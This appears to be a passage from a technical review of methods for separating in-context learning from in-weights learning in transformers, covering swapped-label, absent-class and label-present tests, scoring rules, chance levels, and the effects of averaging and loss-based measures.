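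Networks trained on Omniglot kept a strong preference for the context if the examples in the prompt were always correct, even when the labels never changed. Ku and colleagues suggest that memorising 1,623 labels may be too demanding when the context already gives the answer. The runs were also short. Singh and colleagues trained for up to 50 million steps in 2023, a thousand times as long, so the networks might still have switched to memory with more training.

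The balance between in-context learning (ICL) and in-weights learning (IWL) also shifted during training, in opposite directions on the two tasks. Networks trained on Omniglot with fixed labels began with ICL and gradually moved to IWL. On the sinusoid task, at a medium level of stability, networks began with IWL and later relied more on the context than on their weights, especially when the examples were accurate.

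Ku and colleagues explain the difference by how hard each strategy is to learn. They measured this difficulty as the total loss over a training run in which only one strategy could work. The total was lower for ICL on Omniglot, where a network has to memorise many labels but can match characters fairly easily. It was lower for IWL on curves, because storing one curve is easier than learning to fit any curve from ten points. In both tasks, the network first adopted the strategy with the lower total loss.

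They then made memorising easier by cutting the number of characters from 1,623 to 100. The order on Omniglot reversed: networks started with a score below 0.2 and later switched to ICL. This supports the idea that the difficulty of each strategy helps decide which comes first. The later switch has a simpler explanation. Each label had a 0.05% chance of flipping at every step, or about 25 flips per character over the run, so memorised labels kept going out of date, while the examples in the prompt were right 95% of the time. The learning rate also fell over the run, which may have made late changes harder to store.

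#### Two complications in the score

The sinusoid result partly reflects how the curves change. At each step, the new values of *A* and *φ* are *α* times the old values plus (1 − *α*) times a fresh random draw. A larger *α* makes the values more stable, but it also makes them vary less overall, because they average over more draws. Their long-run standard deviation is √((1 − *α*)/(1 + *α*)) times that of a single draw, which is a third at *α* = 0.8 and 7% at *α* = 0.99. In a more stable environment, one average curve therefore fits most of the training data fairly well. The test curves still come from the full range, so many are unlike those in training. Some of the drop in the score could come from difficulty with unfamiliar curves, which raises *E*_ICL, rather than from a preference for the stored curve. The Omniglot labels avoid this problem because random flips keep 0 and 1 equally common.

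With Omniglot, the labels are drawn independently rather than swapped, so context and memory don't always disagree. With two equally likely labels, the second task gives the query its usual label half the time. Context and memory then lead to the same answer, which doesn't show which one the network used.

How much this matters depends on whether *S* is computed for each query and then averaged, or computed once from the averaged errors. In the first case, every query with matching targets would contribute 0.5, so a network that used only the context would score 0.75 and one that used only its weights would score 0.25. Ku and colleagues report scores below 0.2, so they presumably averaged the errors first. With that method, matching targets barely change a confident network's score but move an uncertain network's score towards 0.5. A network that gives the context's label a probability of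 0.7 on every query scores 0.77 when all the targets conflict and 0.69 when half of them do.

### Which strategy dominates and which are present

A swapped-label test shows whether a network follows the context or its memory when the two conflict, but not whether it can also use the other source. The table gives the expected scores of idealised networks when only the two labels in the context are compared.

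| Network | Neutral-label test | Swapped-label test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ICL only | 100% | 100% |
| IWL only | 50% | 0% |
| Hybrid: pairing from the weights, label from the context | 50% | 0% |
| ICL and IWL, with ICL stronger | 100% | 100% |
| ICL and IWL, with IWL stronger | 100% | 0% |
| Random choice between the two labels | 50% | 50% |

A network can score 0% on the swapped-label test even though its ICL works, if its memory is stronger. Scores of 100% on neutral labels and 0% on swapped ones show that this has happened. A perfect score on both tests doesn't show whether the network has memorised anything.

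Neither test can separate IWL from the hybrid. When the query is X and the context labels X as 24 and Y as 23, the label stored for X (23) is still in the context, beside Y. The hybrid can therefore output 23, just as IWL does. So a score of 0 does not prove IWL, although Singh and colleagues interpreted it that way in 2023, before their paper on the hybrid.

Researchers can look for a strategy that the network overrides by reading out its intermediate layers. In *In-Context Fixation*, Liu (2026) gave language models eight descriptions of animals, all labelled "cat", followed by a description of a dog. In Llama-3.2-1B, a readout from the middle layers favoured "dog" almost 100% of the time, but three layers later this had fallen to 0%. Liu concludes that the model works out the right answer and then overrides it. However, the accuracy figure covers only descriptions of dogs, so a general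 bias towards the word "dog" in the middle layers would produce the same result. This conflict also differs from a label swap because uniform labels give the model no pairing to learn.

Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, offer stronger evidence that both sources can be present when neither clearly dominates. They gave language models prompts with twelve labelled sentences and a query. Each prompt had two versions. In one, the labels had their normal meanings, such as "animal" for sentences about animals and "food" for sentences about food. In the other, the two labels were swapped. For each version, they measured the margin, which is the log-probability of the label that the examples support minus that of the other label.

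Let *R* be the part of the margin that follows the examples and *P* the part that follows the meaning of the words. Both parts support the same label when the labels are normal, so the margin is *R* + *P*, and when the labels are swapped it is *R* − *P*. *R* is therefore half the sum of the two margins, and *P* is half their difference. These are the results for four sizes of Qwen3.

| Parameters | Margin, normal labels | Margin, exchanged labels | *R* | *P* |
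| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 billion | 2.18 | −0.03 | 1.07 | 1.10 |
| 1.7 billion | 3.30 | 0.14 | 1.72 | 1.58 |
| 4 billion | 5.40 | 0.35 | 2.87 | 2.52 |
| 8 billion | 6.74 | 1.05 | 3.90 | 2.85 |

The smallest model has two opposing tendencies of nearly equal strength, each large enough to make one label about three times as likely as the other. With exchanged labels alone, they nearly cancel, so the model appears to have no tendency either way. The table also reproduces Wei and colleagues' finding that larger models follow flipped labels more. This happened because *R* grew faster than *P*, the pull towards the usual meaning, which itself more than doubled from the smallest model to the largest.

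Any two margins can be split this way, so the arithmetic alone does not show that the model contains two separate mechanisms. Gao and Gao therefore also tested the network directly. In the 4-billion-parameter model, they kept 189 attention heads they had identified as relevant, along with some of the late layers, and replaced the output of every other head at the final position. This preserved nearly all of *R*, whereas keeping the same number of randomly chosen heads preserved none of it. Removing the other feed-forward layers reduced the margin by 3.8 units with normal labels but only 1.1 with arbitrary ones, which suggests that much of *P* comes from those layers.

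In the instruction-tuned version of the same model, *R* rose from 2.87 to 7.30 and *P* from 2.52 to 6.75, so both were more than two and a half times as strong. The margin with exchanged labels depends only on their difference, and it went from 0.35 to about 0.55. That comparison alone would not show how much both had grown.

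## Tests in which the query's class is missing from the context

A network that scores 100% on both the neutral-label and the swapped-label test may or may not have memorised the training labels, because it can always find the answer in the context. To find out, the experimenter has to remove the answer from the context. The absent-class test leaves out both the query's class and its label. The label-present test leaves out the class but includes the label, paired with a different character.

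### The absent-class test

Chan and colleagues used the absent-class test as the counterpart to their test on new characters. A program picks nine different training characters, eight for the context and one for the query, and all of them keep their training labels. Singh and colleagues gave a shortened example in 2023:

A 0, C 2, F 5, B 1, Y 24, D 3, H 7, query X.

The correct answer is 23, the label X had in training, but neither X nor 23 appears in the context. The network has to pick 23 from all 1,600 training labels, and a random guess would be right 0.06% of the time.

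Nothing in the sequence connects X with 23. At best, a network could rule out the eight labels that belong to other characters, which improves the odds of a correct guess from 1 in 1,600 to 1 in 1,592. A network that copies a label from the context does worse than guessing, because every label there is wrong. A score well above chance must therefore come from pairings stored in the weights.

This reasoning only works if each class has its own label. In Ku and colleagues' version of Omniglot, where every character has the label 0 or 1, the query's label would usually be in the context by chance.

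If a network trains on all 20 drawings of a character, it has already seen the query drawing and could pass the test by remembering individual drawings. *Unlocking In-Context Learning for Natural Datasets Beyond Language Modelling* instead uses held-out images of the training classes. The network then has to recognise the class in an unfamiliar image and recall its label, so a failure could come from either step.

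The choice of query characters can matter even more. Suppose 1,600 classes have frequencies proportional to the inverse square of their rank, and a network has memorised only the ten most common. It scores 0.6% if the queries come equally from all classes, but 94% if they follow the training frequencies. Singh and colleagues used the training frequencies in their 2023 experiments with skewed data, and they warn that a few classes dominate the test at this level of skew. Chan and colleagues avoided the problem by scoring the ten most common classes separately from the rest. Accuracy on the rare classes stayed at chance however skewed the frequencies were.

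*Dissecting Multimodal In-Context Learning* draws both the context and the query at the training frequencies but keeps the query's class out of the context. With skewed data, the method of exclusion affects which classes are tested. A class that accounts for half of all draws is missing from only 1 in 256 contexts of eight examples, so if every sequence whose context contains the query's class is discarded, the most common classes are almost never tested.

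### Why a low score does not rule out memory

On an absent-class sequence, an induction head has nothing to match, but its attention weights still sum to one, so it copies a wrong label from the context. A network trained only on bursty sequences was never penalised for this, because its training contexts always contained a match. An absent-class context also shows eight characters once each, whereas a bursty context shows two of its characters three times.

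Chan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning*, describe the choice between memory and context with a simple model (the first author is a different Chan). The prediction for a sequence *s* with the query *x* is

*f*(*s*) = *α*(*s*) *g*(*x*) + (1 − *α*(*s*)) *h*(*s*),

where *g* predicts from memory, *h* predicts from the labels in the context, and *α* is a gate between 0 and 1. If the correct label is missing from the context, *h* gives it only a small minimum probability *ε*, and the loss of *h* is log(1/*ε*), or 6.9 for *ε* = 0.001. A good gate would therefore switch to memory. But *α* depends on the whole sequence, and bursty training provides no information about its value for contexts without the answer. A network could have an excellent *g* and still fail the test because its gate stays on *h*. In their own experiments, they trained on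 a mixture of relevant and irrelevant contexts and used only irrelevant ones to measure in-weights learning, so the network had met the test's kind of context before.

The networks in the 2022 experiments with 90% bursty sequences were also trained on the kind of sequence used in this test. Nearly all of the other 10% were absent-class sequences. At 32 sequences per step, 500,000 steps include about 1.6 million of them, or about a thousand for each of 1,600 characters. Singh and colleagues attribute these networks' much higher scores to this training.

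However, those extra sequences also push a network to memorise labels. Without any stored labels, its loss on them can't fall below about 7.4, which adds 0.74 to the average loss over all sequences. Singh and colleagues make the same point to explain why memory was bound to take over in the mixed runs. The higher scores could therefore mean that the networks had stored more labels, were better at using stored labels without help from the context, or both, and the test can't separate these explanations.

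In 2022, Chan and colleagues found that in-weights learning fell as the share of bursty sequences rose. The test also becomes less familiar as that share rises, so the size of the effect is uncertain. They also found that in-weights learning fell as the number of classes grew from 100 to 1,600. This is better evidence that having many classes reduces memorising, because they kept the bursty share at 90%, which made the test format equally familiar to every network. Each class comes up less often when there are more of them, but even with the same number of exposures per class, the network with 1,600 classes was much slower to memorise.

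When Singh and colleagues trained networks only on sequences in which the query's class was missing from the context, the networks learned to answer from memory, and wider networks did so better. A low score on this kind of test is therefore probably not due to a lack of storage capacity.

There is also evidence that a network can store more in its weights than the test detects. In 2025, Singh and colleagues trained a small transformer on bursty sequences with 12,800 classes. After a very long run, it scored 0.08% on the absent-class test, ten times the chance level of 0.008%, though they say this could be noise. They then removed all the attention heads, which left only the direct path from the query to the output. This path can't use the context, but its output was higher for the correct label than for one other label 62.46% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

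Those two results are compatible. If the correct label ranks above another label 62% of the time, then on average about 38% of the other labels, or some 4,800 out of 12,800, rank above it. A memory that weak almost never ranks the correct label first, so it has little effect on the score in a test that counts only first place.

A rising score is easier to interpret than a low one. Kapl and colleagues trained networks on bursty sequences and never on the test itself, yet the networks' accuracy on the test rose as their accuracy on new characters declined. The rise shows that the networks had stored labels and could use them, although they may have begun storing them well before accuracy rose.

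These tests show that one architecture memorised less than another only if both cope equally well with the change of format. In the same experiments, a network that applied four layers three times over had about the same ICL accuracy as one that grew from four layers to 12 during training, but much lower accuracy from memory. It may have memorised less because it had only a third as many separate layers in which to store labels, or it may have stored the labels but been worse at using them in an unfamiliar context.

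### Putting the label back

In bursty training, the correct label is always somewhere in the context. Singh and colleagues suspected that this encourages a network to copy its answer from there, so in an appendix to the 2023 paper they introduced the label-present test, which they call "IWL-copy-available". It takes an absent-class sequence and replaces one randomly chosen label with the correct answer:

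A 0, C 2, F 5, B 23, Y 24, D 3, H 7, query X.

Only the label after B has changed, from 1 to 23. The context still doesn't show that 23 belongs to X, and if anything suggests that it belongs to B. But a network that can copy labels and has some memory of X can now use both.

The table gives the expected scores for contexts of eight pairs with 1,600 possible labels, when only the correct label counts.

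| Network | Absent-class test | Label-present test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| IWL only | 100% | 100% |
| Hybrid: pairing from the weights, label from the context | 0% | 100% |
| ICL only, copying some label when nothing matches | 0% | 12.5% |
| Random choice among the labels in the context | 0% | 12.5% |
| Random choice among all labels | 0.06% | 0.06% |

The two versions of a sequence differ in a single label, so if a network gets only one right, the presence of that label caused the different result. The gap between the two scores therefore measures how much the network depends on having the label available to copy.

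Part of the gap has nothing to do with memory, though, because a network that has stored no pairings still gets one answer in eight right by copying at random. Let *r* be the share of characters whose labels the network can recall unaided, and *d* the share for which it also needs to see the label. If it copies a random label from the context in all other cases, the absent-class score is *r* and the label-present score is

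*r* + *d* + (1 − *r* − *d*)/8.

With scores of 10% and 40%, *r* is 0.10 and *d* is about 0.21. Lucky copying accounts for nearly nine of the 30 percentage points between the two scores.

Singh and colleagues tried the label-present test on networks with a frozen image encoder, trained on 1,600 or 12,800 classes. Accuracy was higher and began to rise sooner than on the absent-class test. They recommend the label-present test as an earlier sign that a network is moving away from ICL. Someone who used only the absent-class test would date the start of memorising too late.

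The earlier rise has two possible explanations. A memory too weak to pick one label out of 1,600 may be strong enough to pick one out of eight, so the label-present score could rise first even if the network is only getting better at recalling labels. Or the network may have learned a procedure that needs the label in the context and would fail without it, however strong the memory. Either explanation would produce a gap, and the size of the gap doesn't show which is correct. Singh and colleagues (2025) found that the label-present score reached 98.7% while the absent-class score stayed near zero, and they also examined the attention heads to identify the hybrid strategy.

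The label-present test is closer to training than the absent-class test, but it still differs from training because the query's class is missing and B has a label that it never had in training. The eight-pair version also lacks the repeated characters of a bursty context, which an experimenter could restore by showing two other characters three times each. The two-pair version from 2025 doesn't need these repeats, because its training contexts also show two different characters once each.

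### Common and rare tokens

Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, separated the use of memory from the use of context by varying how often tokens occur. Their sequences contain tokens instead of images and labels. Each sequence has four pairs of tokens followed by the first token of one pair, and the network must predict that token's partner. Sixteen common tokens always have the same partner, so the network can memorise these pairs. The rare tokens get new random embeddings in every training batch, so the network can't memorise anything lasting about them.

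The ICL test uses only rare tokens and includes the query's pair in the context. The IWL test uses only common tokens and shuffles the context so that the query's pair is absent. It is safe to assume that correct answers on the ICL test come from the context, because the rare tokens' changing embeddings rule out a stored answer. The IWL test has the same weakness as the absent-class test, because it relies on the assumption that a network with stored pairs will use them when the context doesn't help.

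That assumption did not hold for this network. After training, it scored 77% on the ICL test and only 22% on the IWL test. Musat and colleagues then broke its weights down into 28 components with known functions, one of which maps each common token to its partner. When they kept only that component, the IWL score rose to 99%. The network had stored nearly all the pairs, but its in-context circuit interfered with recalling them.

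The two tests also differ in how familiar they are to the model. During training, tokens were rare with probability 0.9. If that applies independently to each pair, about two thirds of the training sequences contained only rare tokens, like the ICL test. Only about one in 10,000 contained only common tokens, or about six of the 64,000 sequences in the whole run. The low IWL score therefore comes from a test that is unfamiliar both because it contains only common tokens and because the query's pair is missing from the context.

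The shuffling may also leave the correct answer in the context, next to another token. The network scored 10% on the IWL test when only the induction circuit remained. That circuit outputs tokens it finds in the context, so it probably could not have scored 10% if the answer were never there. In that respect, the test falls between the absent-class and label-present tests.

### Random contexts and empty ones

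In real language tasks, it's hard to say that anything is absent from the context. In translation, for example, a randomly chosen example sentence may share a few words or a grammatical pattern with the query sentence. Malu, Malu and colleagues (2026) met this problem in *Contrast Matters*, a study of in-context fine-tuning, which is further training of a language model on prompts that contain worked examples. They fine-tuned four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, mainly on translation.

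One measure of in-weights learning, the IWL score, compares a model's outputs for the same input, one with randomly chosen examples in the prompt and the other with no examples. The score is the average similarity of the two outputs. If a model gives the same translation either way, it presumably didn't need the examples.

This design doesn't require a clean separation between related and unrelated examples, but its score doesn't depend on whether the output is correct. A model that always produces the same wrong translation gets the highest possible score, as does one that learned nothing from fine-tuning and whose output isn't affected by the examples. A high score shows that random examples don't change the output, but not that the output reflects something the model has learned, which has to be assumed. Absent-class accuracy doesn't need this assumption because it counts only correct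 answers.

Unfamiliar contexts can also lower the IWL score. Malu and colleagues trained some models with random examples and others with examples similar to the input. The score rose steadily in the models trained with random examples and was clearly lower in those trained with similar ones. But random examples are normal for the first group and much less familiar to the second. Malu and colleagues leave open whether the models trained with similar examples had learned less in their weights or were distracted by irrelevant examples. Either way, the weakness matters in practice, because these models also translated less accurately in most settings when the prompt contained no similar examples.

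Malu and colleagues measured copying separately. They put a paraphrase of the input and its correct translation in the prompt, then shuffled the prompt's translations so that none matched its source sentence. A model that uses the context properly should output whatever translation now follows the paraphrase. The copy score is the greatest similarity between the output and any other translation in the prompt. They call this a stress test because such prompts don't occur in training or in use.

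The shuffled prompt still contains the correct translation, but it is paired with the wrong sentence, much as 23 is paired with B in the label-present test. A model that ignores the examples and translates the input correctly from its weights may therefore produce something close to that translation, which would count as copying. Malu and colleagues measure the similarity with BLEU, which counts shared words and phrases. This reduces the problem, because a correct translation in different words scores lower than an exact copy. The problem also can't explain their main result, because better translation from memory would have raised the copy score, but that score fell during training with random examples while the IWL score rose.

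## How answers are scored

In every test, the transformer assigns a probability to each possible label. To score its answer, the experimenter must choose which labels to compare. Tests of in-context learning usually compare only the labels in the context, while the absent-class test compares all of them. The two scores therefore differ in how hard it is to get a correct answer, as well as in the sequences used.

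### Restricted and full scoring

Suppose that a network with 1,600 labels takes the held-out-class test. The context gives the character P the label 0 and the character Q the label 1, and the query is P. The network produces these probabilities:

| Label | Probability |
| --- | --- |
| 0 (correct) | 0.20 |
| 1 (the other context label) | 0.05 |
| 57 | 0.30 |
| The remaining 1,597 labels, none above 0.01 | 0.45 in total |

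Restricted scoring compares only 0 and 1, the labels in the context. Label 0 has the higher probability, so the output is scored as correct. Full scoring compares all 1,600 labels. Label 57 has the highest probability and would be the network's actual answer, so the same output is scored as wrong. The network has still taken something from the context, since it gives 0 four times the probability of 1.

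If we apply both rules to the same sequences, the full score can't be higher than the restricted one, because a label that beats all the others also beats the other context label. The rules disagree only when the top label comes from outside the context. If that happens on 30% of the sequences, the two scores differ by at most 30 percentage points. It therefore helps to know how often a network answers with a context label, right or wrong, which Reddy tracked during training and called context-label accuracy.

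Chan and colleagues used restricted scoring for their main ICL tests, partly because it keeps the chance level at 50% even when the number of labels varies between experiments. It also prevents a network from beating chance by copying a random label from the context, as Reddy's networks did early in training.

Restricted scoring can't show when a network learns to copy. In Singh and colleagues' 2024 experiment with reshuffled labels, restricted accuracy would have been 50% from the start, hiding the rise from 20% to the 50% plateau.

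### When the context lacks the correct label

Restricted scoring doesn't work for the absent-class test because it excludes the correct answer. If the context contains the labels 2 and 24 and the answer is 23, every network scores 0%, even one with a perfect memory. In their 2025 paper, Singh and colleagues called the restricted score meaningless for this test and used full scoring instead.

The label-present test can be scored under either rule, but the results mean different things. Under restricted scoring with two pairs in the context, the correct label only has to score higher than one other label, which is how the network without attention heads reached 62.46%. Restricted scoring limits the choice to the context labels, whereas a network with the hybrid strategy chooses among those labels even without that limit.

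Full scoring measures accuracy across all 12,800 labels, so the scoring rule does not narrow the network's choice. Singh and colleagues used it when they extended their main run to 16 times its original length. The label-present score still levelled off near its maximum, so the network itself was narrowing the choice.

### Chance levels and the height of curves

The table gives the score of a network that guesses evenly among the labels that compete.

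| Study | ICL test | Absent-class test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chan and colleagues | 1/2 | Usually 1/1,600 (0.063%) |
| Singh and colleagues, 2023 | 1/2 | 1/1,600, or 1/12,800 with more classes |
| Singh and colleagues, 2025 | 1/2 | 1/12,800 (0.008%) |
| Kapl and colleagues | 1/2 | 1/1,623 (0.062%) |

For Kapl and colleagues, full scoring includes the labels of the ten held-out characters, which were never correct in training.

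Because the chance levels are so far apart, the heights of raw ICL and IWL curves are not comparable. Suppose a network scores 60% on an ICL test and 20% on the absent-class test. It may look as if ICL is three times as strong, but a network that had learned nothing would already score 50% on the first test and almost zero on the second. A common correction rescales accuracy so that chance becomes 0 and a perfect score stays at 1:

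corrected score = (*a* − *c*)/(1 − *c*),

where *a* is the accuracy and *c* the chance level. Kapl and colleagues use it to average language-model results on multiple-choice tasks with different numbers of options. Here it turns 60% into 20% and leaves the other 20% almost unchanged, so the two scores come out about equal.

The correction gives chance and perfect accuracy the same scores under both methods, but scores in between are still not comparable. Restricted scoring with two labels compares the correct label with one other, while full scoring may compare it with 1,599. Suppose every label's output varies randomly with a standard deviation of 1, and the correct label's output is higher by 2 on average. The correct label's output is then higher than a given other label's 92% of the time, but higher than all 1,599 others only about 10% of the time. The corrected scores are 84% and 10%,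 although the signal is equally strong in both cases. The point where an ICL curve crosses an IWL curve therefore has no special meaning.

A score can also be many times chance and still be negligible. In the 2025 experiment, the absent-class score was ten times chance, but only 0.08% of answers were correct.

The number of test sequences determines whether a score of 0.08% is evidence of any memory. With 1,250 sequences, 0.08% is a single correct answer, and a network that guesses has about a 9% chance of getting at least one right. With 10,000 sequences, it is eight correct answers. Guessing would give 0.8 on average, so eight are very unlikely to be luck. Even then, the network could hardly ever answer from memory alone, and Singh and colleagues consider the contribution of pure in-weights learning negligible.

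### Networks trained on skewed frequencies

In an appendix, Chan and colleagues rescored their ICL tests under the full rule and found the same overall patterns. They advise caution in comparing networks with different numbers of labels, because the chance level also differs.

The full rule did add information about the networks trained on class frequencies proportional to 1/rank, the setting in which ICL and in-weights learning coexisted. These networks did very well when the scoring compared only the two context labels, and less well, though still significantly better than chance, when it compared all labels. Chan and colleagues attributed the difference to these networks answering with a context label less often than networks in the other settings. Many of their outputs must have ranked the correct label above the other context label but below a label from outside the context, as in the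 example above.

Chan and colleagues conclude that a network can process a sequence both from the context and from its weights, even if it is "unsure" which result to output. The scores fit this conclusion but don't settle it, because they don't show which labels from outside the context the network chose. If it usually chose the label of a training character that resembles the query, the weights are probably supplying a competing answer. If the labels it chose have nothing to do with the query, the network may simply be poor at copying from the context. A habit of answering with the most common labels can't explain these choices, because the most common labels in these experiments were 0 and 1, the same ones used in the context.

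### Accuracy and loss

Accuracy depends only on which label is most probable, so it isn't affected by changes in probability that leave the same label on top. Suppose a wrong label has a probability of 0.50 while the probability of the correct label, *p*, rises from 0.05 to 0.45. Accuracy on that sequence stays at zero, but the loss, −log *p*, falls from 3.00 to 0.80. Once the correct label becomes the most probable, accuracy jumps to 100%. It stays there as *p* rises from 0.55 to 0.99, while the loss falls further, from 0.60 to 0.01. A sudden jump in accuracy can therefore result from a gradual change in *p*.

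Both effects occur in practice. In the 2023 experiments by Singh and colleagues, training loss kept falling after training accuracy had reached 100%. In 2025, they noticed that performance on the label-present test briefly worsened and then recovered when they went back to the loss curves of a run whose accuracy they had already plotted.

Relying on accuracy has also affected conclusions about language models. Min and colleagues reported in 2022 that randomly labeling the examples in a prompt barely hurts performance. Kossen and colleagues repeated the experiment and also measured the probability of the correct label. On film reviews, random labels greatly reduced accuracy in only one of four Falcon models, but they lowered the average log-probability of the correct label in all four, by 0.13 to 0.34. The basic 7-billion-parameter model's drop of 0.20 is equivalent to multiplying the probability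 by 0.82. Kossen and colleagues list the failure to measure probability as one possible reason for the earlier conclusion, along with the use of only 16 examples per prompt and mostly smaller models.

Loss can also separate the two skills that full scoring mixes together. Let *c* now be the total probability of the labels in the context and *p* the probability of the correct one. Then

−log *p* = −log *c* − log(*p*/*c*).

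The first term is small if the network gives most of its probability to the context labels, and the second is small if most of that probability goes to the correct one. In the example with label 57, *c* is 0.25 and *p* is 0.20, so the first term is 1.39 and the second is 0.22, for a total loss of 1.61. Most of the loss comes from the probability given to labels outside the context.

The same split describes the plateau in the 2024 experiment. A network that spreads its probability evenly over five labels has a loss of log 5, or 1.61, with 0.92 from the first term and 0.69 from the second. At the plateau the loss was log 2, or 0.69, because the first term had fallen to about zero while the second had not improved. Singh and colleagues add that the network tended to give the two context labels equal probability rather than confidently choosing one at random.

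A weakness of loss is that a few confident errors can dominate the average. If a network gives the correct label a probability of 0.99 on 99 sequences and one in a million on the hundredth, its accuracy is 99% and its average loss is 0.15. More than 90% of that loss comes from the single error.

### Averages over sequences and training runs

Averaging over sequences can hide differences in behaviour. At the end of training in the 2025 experiment, each of the eight attention heads in the second layer gave roughly 80% of its attention to the correct label on average, but two heads could differ widely on individual sequences. Singh and colleagues suspect that the heads divide the 12,800 pairings among themselves in a complicated way, rather than all using the same mechanism.

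Averaging over training runs blurs the timing of changes. Suppose six networks each jump from 12.5% to 100%, but at different steps. After three have jumped, the average is 56%, a score none of the six has. The averaged curve climbs in small stages, although every network learned abruptly. Reddy avoided this by shifting the curves of six runs so that ICL accuracy crossed 50% at the same point in all of them. The curves then had very similar shapes. The shift preserves the sharpness of the jump but hides how much the timing varied.

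Averaging several runs can also make a decline look more gradual than it is in a typical single run, because ICL may fade at different times in different runs. Singh and colleagues found in 2025 that different starting weights changed the time at which ICL faded but not the general shape of the curves.

A mean is most misleading when the runs differ in outcome, not just in timing. In a 2023 experiment, Singh and colleagues replaced the drawings with word embeddings from the LLaMA language models, grouped into classes. ICL usually emerged and then faded, but with one set of starting weights it never emerged. If one run reaches 90% on an ICL test and another stays at 50%, a reader who sees only the mean of 70% could wrongly conclude that moderate ICL is typical.

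Smoothing has a similar effect within a single run. Kapl and colleagues saved their networks every 50,000 steps, with some extra saves early on, and plotted each run as a moving average over 51 saved versions. For most of the run, each plotted point therefore covers 2.5 million steps, and a sudden change would look like a gradual one spread over that many steps. The scores quoted in their text are unsmoothed.

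The shaded bands around the curves can show different statistics in different papers. Chan and colleagues show the standard deviation across three or five runs. Kapl and colleagues show the standard error across four runs in their fixed-label experiment. This is the standard deviation divided by √4, so the same spread between runs would make their bands half as wide as Chan and colleagues' bands.

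## Networks that hold both strategies at once

A network can have both strategies in its weights but give only one answer to each query. Memory and context may both contribute to every answer, with the stronger one deciding it, or the network may rely on memory for some classes and on context for others. In either case, a single test score can make one strategy look absent.

### Adding memory and context

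Nguyen and Reddy (2024), in *Differential Learning Kinetics Govern the Transition from Memorization to Generalization*, used a simplified version of the Omniglot task. They drew *K* random 63-component vectors and randomly gave each a fixed label, +1 or −1. Each training sequence shows 100 of these items with their labels, then repeats one of them without its label as the query. Because the context always contains an exact copy of the query, the network can either look up the label there or memorise it.

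They trained a one-layer transformer with an attention layer followed by a multi-layer perceptron. Their ICL test uses new vectors with new labels, as in the held-out-class test. Their IWL test uses training items but leaves the query's item out of the context. With far fewer than 10,000 training items, the network did well on the IWL test and failed the ICL test. With far more, the results reversed.

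To explain this, Nguyen and Reddy proposed a simpler model. Its output is a single number *z*, called a logit, which gives the label +1 a probability of 1/(1 + e^−*z*). The logit is the sum of two parts:

*z* = *z*_memory + *z*_context.

The perceptron computes *z*_memory from the query alone. Attention computes *z*_context by taking a weighted average of the labels in the context and multiplying it by a learned strength *w*. A second learned number controls how sharply attention concentrates on items similar to the query.

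The model assumes that the two parts work independently. This is plausible because the query contains everything needed to recall its label, and the attention output contains everything needed to copy one. But the transformer's perceptron receives both together and could combine them in other ways. Nguyen and Reddy stress that they did not derive the model from the transformer, and the evidence for it comes from its predictions.

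One prediction links the losses on the two tests once the network has acquired ICL:

*L*_IWL ≈ −½ log *L*_ICL.

At that stage *w* is large and memory is still weak. On the ICL test, attention finds the copy of the query and adds *w* in favour of the correct label, so the loss is about e^−*w*. The IWL test has no copy, and attention is now so sharp that it picks the single item most similar to the query and adds *w* in favour of that item's label, which is right half the time. The loss is almost zero when the label is right and about *w* when it is wrong, so the average is about *w*/2. Since *w* is about −log *L*_ICL, the IWL loss is about −½ log *L*_ICL. For *w* = 5, the ICL loss is about 0.007 and the IWL loss is about 2.5.

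A network that gave each label a probability of one half would have a loss of only 0.69 on the IWL test. Both networks are 50% accurate, but the loss shows that one of them keeps copying labels when there is nothing to match.

Nguyen and Reddy compared the two losses in runs of the full transformer and found a close match with the formula. This is good evidence that the context circuit stays active when the query's item is missing, because a network with that circuit off would have a loss of 0.69 or less. It is weaker evidence that the contributions of memory and context add together, since the derivation treats memory as negligible.

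### A worked example

Suppose a copied label adds *a* to the logit in favour of that label, and a memorised label adds *m*. For new items, memory adds nothing. The values below are invented for illustration. Each entry shows the logit in favour of the answer the test counts as right, followed by the score.

| Test | *a* = 3, *m* = 2 | *a* = 3, *m* = 4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Held-out-class | 3: 100% | 3: 100% |
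| Swapped-label | 3 − 2 = 1: 100% | 3 − 4 = −1: 0% |
| Absent-class | 2 + 3 = 5 or 2 − 3 = −1: 50% | 4 + 3 = 7 or 4 − 3 = 1: 100% |

With *m* = 2, the network would score 100% on the absent-class test if it used only memory, because a logit of 2 is enough when nothing opposes it. But it scores at chance on that test and follows the context whenever it can, so it looks as if it had memorised nothing.

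With *m* = 4, the swapped-label score is 0% and the absent-class score is 100%. The context circuit has not changed, because *a* is still 3, and the held-out-class score is still 100%. Someone who saw only the first two scores might wrongly conclude that the network had lost its ICL. Those two scores both change when *m* passes *a*. The loss changes more gradually. On the absent-class test, it is 0.66 with *m* = 2 and 0.16 with *m* = 4.

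The result for new items depends on the assumption that memory adds nothing for them. For networks in which memory dominates, Nguyen and Reddy instead assume that the perceptron is as confident about a new item as about a trained one, but that its choice of label is arbitrary. With *m* = 4, memory would then outweigh the context on half of the new items, and the held-out-class score would fall to 50% with *a* still at 3. Assuming that memory adds nothing is more realistic for Omniglot with 1,600 labels, because the label that memory scores highest for a new character is rarely 0 or 1, and restricted scoring ignores all the others.

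The absent-class score also depends on how attention behaves when nothing matches. If attention spread evenly over all 100 items, the positive and negative labels would nearly cancel, so the context would typically contribute about 0.3 instead of 3. A memory of *m* = 2 would then almost always give the right answer. With 1,600 labels and sharp attention, the copied label is always wrong, so the score for *m* = 2 would be 0% rather than 50%.

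### What a two-label task cannot test

A neutral-label test must give each class a label that doesn't conflict with anything the network has stored about the two classes. That is impossible when +1 and −1 are the only labels, because any label the context gives an item is either its old label or the opposite one. If an experimenter reassigns the labels at random, the label in the context matches the stored label for half of the queries and is its opposite for the rest. The network with *m* = 4 would score 100% on the matching queries and 0% on the others, or 50% overall. In a true neutral-label test it would score 100%, because the old labels would not be among the possible answers.

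A neutral-label test on two classes with different trained labels requires at least four labels, the two trained ones and two others. If the classes share a trained label, three are enough.

A two-label task can't separate the absent-class test from the label-present test. If the context contains 100 random labels, the chance that the correct label is missing is less than one in 10³⁰. Nguyen and Reddy's IWL test is therefore a label-present test in practice. A network with the hybrid strategy, which recalls the pairing but needs the label in the context, would pass it as easily as one that uses pure IWL.

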